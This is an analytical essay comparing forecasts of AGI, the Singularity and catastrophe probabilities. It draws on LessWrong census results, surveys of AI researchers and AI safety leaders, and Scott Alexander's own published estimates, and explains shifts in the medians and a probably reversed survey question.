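No reader survey is known to have asked when AGI will arrive. Only the 2022 survey is known to have asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the median and spread of those answers are missing. On timing, the 2016 essay experiment asked only for a rating of how likely human-level AI is before 2100.

The nearest substitute is the LessWrong census, which Alexander started and others have since taken over, as *The LessWrong Community Census* explains. Its respondents have estimated the year of the Singularity and the probability of global catastrophe, and have done so in some cases for more than a decade.

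According to *2022 Survey Results*, 88 of that year's 186 census respondents had also taken the 2022 survey of Alexander's readers. Those 88 were only about 1.2% of the 7,341 people who took the reader survey, so the census covers a very small part of the blog's audience. That part also has unusually close ties to AI. In the 2024 census, 15.4% of respondents worked or studied in AI, and just over half considered themselves at least partly members of the AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The blog's other readers could easily have quite different expectations.

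### When LessWrong users expect the Singularity

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI drives technological change so fast that nobody can predict what follows. AGI is a level of ability, and reaching it wouldn't necessarily bring on the Singularity immediately. Someone might expect AGI in 2030 but think that chip shortages, slow experiments or regulation would hold back other technological change for decades.

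In 2023 and 2024 the question was "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?" The exact wording from 2014 is missing, but it probably hasn't changed much, because the current organiser, who writes as Screwtape, lists the question among the census's traditional ones. In the table, a quarter of respondents gave a date at or before the first quartile, and a quarter gave one at or after the third.

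| Census | Respondents | Answered this question | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,503 | 1,177 | 2060 | 2090 | 2150 | 2143 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| 2023 | 558 | 397 | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 | 2051 |
| 2024 | 279 | 201 | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 | 2677 |

The 2024 mean is more than 600 years later than the median because of a handful of answers. Screwtape removed eight that were either in the past or later than the year 3000, and the mean fell from 2676.9 to 2062.4. The average of those eight answers must therefore have been about

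$$\frac{201 \times 2676.9 - 193 \times 2062.4}{8} \approx 17{,}500.$$

The median was 2040 with or without the outliers. In 2023 the outliers lowered the mean instead of raising it. Six people gave years in the past, averaging roughly the year 715, and removing them raised the mean from 2051 to 2071. The median again stayed at 2040. *2014 Survey Results* similarly warns that the mean depends almost entirely on which silly answers get deleted. Because a few answers can change the mean this much, the medians are the only figures worth comparing.

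### A fifty-year shift

The median year respondents gave moved from 2090 in 2014 to 2040 in 2023. At least three-quarters gave 2060 or later in 2014, while at least three-quarters gave 2060 or earlier in 2023.

Although the sample shrank a lot, to 397, random variation is far too small to explain a shift of this size. A change in who took part is a more plausible explanation. Only 31% of the 2023 respondents said they had taken an earlier census, so most had not answered in 2014. The share working or studying in AI also rose from 2.8% to 15.6%, and those people may expect faster progress than other respondents.

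They can't account for most of the change, though. Suppose every one of them answered 2060 or earlier, and that they were as likely as anyone else to answer the question. The share of the remaining respondents who gave 2060 or earlier would still be at least

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.156}{1 - 0.156} \approx 0.70.$$

In 2014 the share was less than half of all respondents, since the median answer was 2090. So expectations among LessWrong users outside AI almost certainly moved earlier too. Existing members may have changed their minds, or newcomers may have expected earlier dates.

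It's unclear when this shift happened. Screwtape took over the census by 2022, and the Singularity figures from the censuses between 2014 and 2023 are missing, so most of the shift could have come before or after ChatGPT's release. The answers hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, even though the number of respondents halved.

The 2023 census also had a question closer to AGI, about when AI would "be able to do intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". The median was 2030, with quartiles of 2026 and 2035, from 425 answers. Thirty-one people gave 2023 or earlier. Screwtape conceded that they had a point, because the question doesn't say how many of these tasks AI has to manage. Removing their answers left the median at 2030. The published 2024 results contain no matching question.

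A typical respondent may expect a wait between the two events that is longer or shorter than the ten years between 2030 and 2040. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* reports polls on the Effective Altruism Forum in which the median date for the world going "crazy" was about one year after the median date for AGI. When the pollster matched each person's two forecasts, the gap was about three years. The pollster, by contrast, expected the crazy period to begin six years before AGI, partly because of a model in which economic growth takes off well before full automation.

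Results are missing for the newer *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), which was open for responses until at least 7 January 2026, with an analysis promised for later that month. Screwtape had copied the 2024 questions and then made changes, according to *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* (2025), so the census may well still include the Singularity question.

### A catastrophe question that probably changed direction

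The censuses also asked for a probability under the label "Global Catastrophic Risk". The median was 80% in 2014, 65% in 2023 and 30% in 2024. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that LessWrong users became much less worried about catastrophe while coming to expect the Singularity half a century earlier.

There is a better explanation. The full wording is missing for all three years, but the 2014 and 2023 questions probably asked for the chance of *avoiding* a catastrophe. In 2024 Screwtape labelled the question "fixed", which would make sense if he had turned it round. Subtracting the earlier answers from 100 gives a much more plausible series:

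| Census | Answered | Published quartiles and median | Probable chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,394 | 55%, 80%, 90% | 10%, 20%, 45% |
| 2023 | 493 | 30%, 65%, 80% | 20%, 35%, 70% |
| 2024 | 236 | 10%, 30%, 65% | 10%, 30%, 65% |

The 2014 correlations suggest the same thing. People who gave higher percentages tended to agree less with MIRI's mission (a correlation of −0.17) and to have given less money to MIRI and its sister organisation (−0.13). The results post calls this pattern weird, which it would be if a high number meant a high risk, but it is the pattern one would expect if a high number meant that humanity would probably be fine.

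If this reading is right, the median chance of catastrophe rose from about 20% in 2014 to about 30% in 2024. The published numbers alone seem to show a steep fall, so it would help to find the original forms before using this series.

Even the corrected figures aren't estimates of AI risk, because a person could give a high chance of catastrophe without worrying about AI. In 2014, respondents also picked a type of global catastrophic risk. An engineered pandemic came first with 20.6%, followed by unfriendly AI with 16.2% and nuclear war with 15.8%.

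The 2014 reader survey's ratings of MIRI are missing, but ratings from that year's census are available. Census respondents rated MIRI's mission 3.90 out of 5 on average and its effectiveness 3.23. These averages include some of the blog readers missing from Alexander's own sample.

### AI researchers and safety leaders

Two other groups gave dates for events closer to AGI. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered a long survey about the future of their field. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk answered a much shorter survey and agreed to share their answers. The summit's organisers described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety.

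| Group | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong users, 2023 | AI can do intellectual tasks that human experts do | 2030 |
| LessWrong users, 2024 | the Singularity | 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 50% chance that machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 50% chance that machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | 50% chance that machines can do over 90% of 2025 jobs better and more cheaply | 2033 |

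The researchers' two dates are 69 years apart, although the two events should be close together because occupations are made up of tasks. One LessWrong commenter took the gap as a sign that the typical researcher hadn't thought about the question enough. The gap is also a reason for caution about surveys like Alexander's, because a change of wording moved the researchers' answer by more than LessWrong's median moved between 2014 and 2023.

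The safety leaders' definition of AGI includes physical work such as construction and haircuts. Several respondents said this made their dates later, by one to three years in one case. The definition also concerns what machines *could* do, so AGI would count as achieved even if most employers hadn't adopted it. Half of the leaders gave dates between 2031 and 2036, and none gave a date after 2045.

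This close agreement partly reflects who was surveyed. As one commenter on the results noted, people who expect AGI in the distant future have less reason to make a career of AI safety. The leaders also answered more than two years after the researchers, so some of the difference between the groups may come from AI progress in the meantime.

The researchers and the leaders gave a year by which they saw a 50% chance, but LessWrong's question just asked for a year. Users could have named the year they considered most likely, the midpoint of their uncertainty or a date by which they felt fairly sure.

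The leaders' median for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%. The middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. The question includes causes other than AI, and one respondent said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The total also depends heavily on disempowerment. Another respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, which they thought might not be bad.

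The 2022 reader survey asked only about AI destroying humanity. Its median isn't known, but even a median far below 25% wouldn't show that readers were less worried than the safety leaders.

### Alexander's own forecasts

In *My AI Opinions*, published on 11 June, Alexander (2026) gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no nuclear war or similar disaster and no international pause on AI research. His definition of AGI covers only knowledge work, so it doesn't require robotics to catch up. His most likely scenario has AGI in 2031, three years before his 50% date. He could therefore have answered a question like LessWrong's with either year.

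His headline figure for catastrophe, or "p(doom)", is 20%. He reaches it by imagining a point after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to get there would want to. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential, such as a partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war along the way. On the broader definition of existential risk, his numbers add up to

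$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.30 = 0.44.$$

That makes his 20% a poor match for the safety leaders' 25%, which covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

He doesn't claim much precision. He thinks there is about a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return, and says this should perhaps lower his estimate to 12%. He leaves it at 20%, partly because a pause would mostly delay the danger and partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that were going to turn out well anyway. He also admits he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

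None of these are his readers' views. He describes himself as more optimistic about alignment than the average person who thinks about AI safety, and more pessimistic than the average member of the public. His readers' 2025 ratings were spread across the whole scale, so many of them must disagree with him in one direction or the other.

At the end of *My AI Opinions*, Alexander links to a form where readers who disagree can enter their own numbers, and he promises to report the results within a few weeks. Those results are missing. They would be the first known AGI dates from his readers, but they probably wouldn't be typical of his readership, because the invitation is aimed at people who disagree and everyone who reached the form by reading the post had just seen Alexander's answers.
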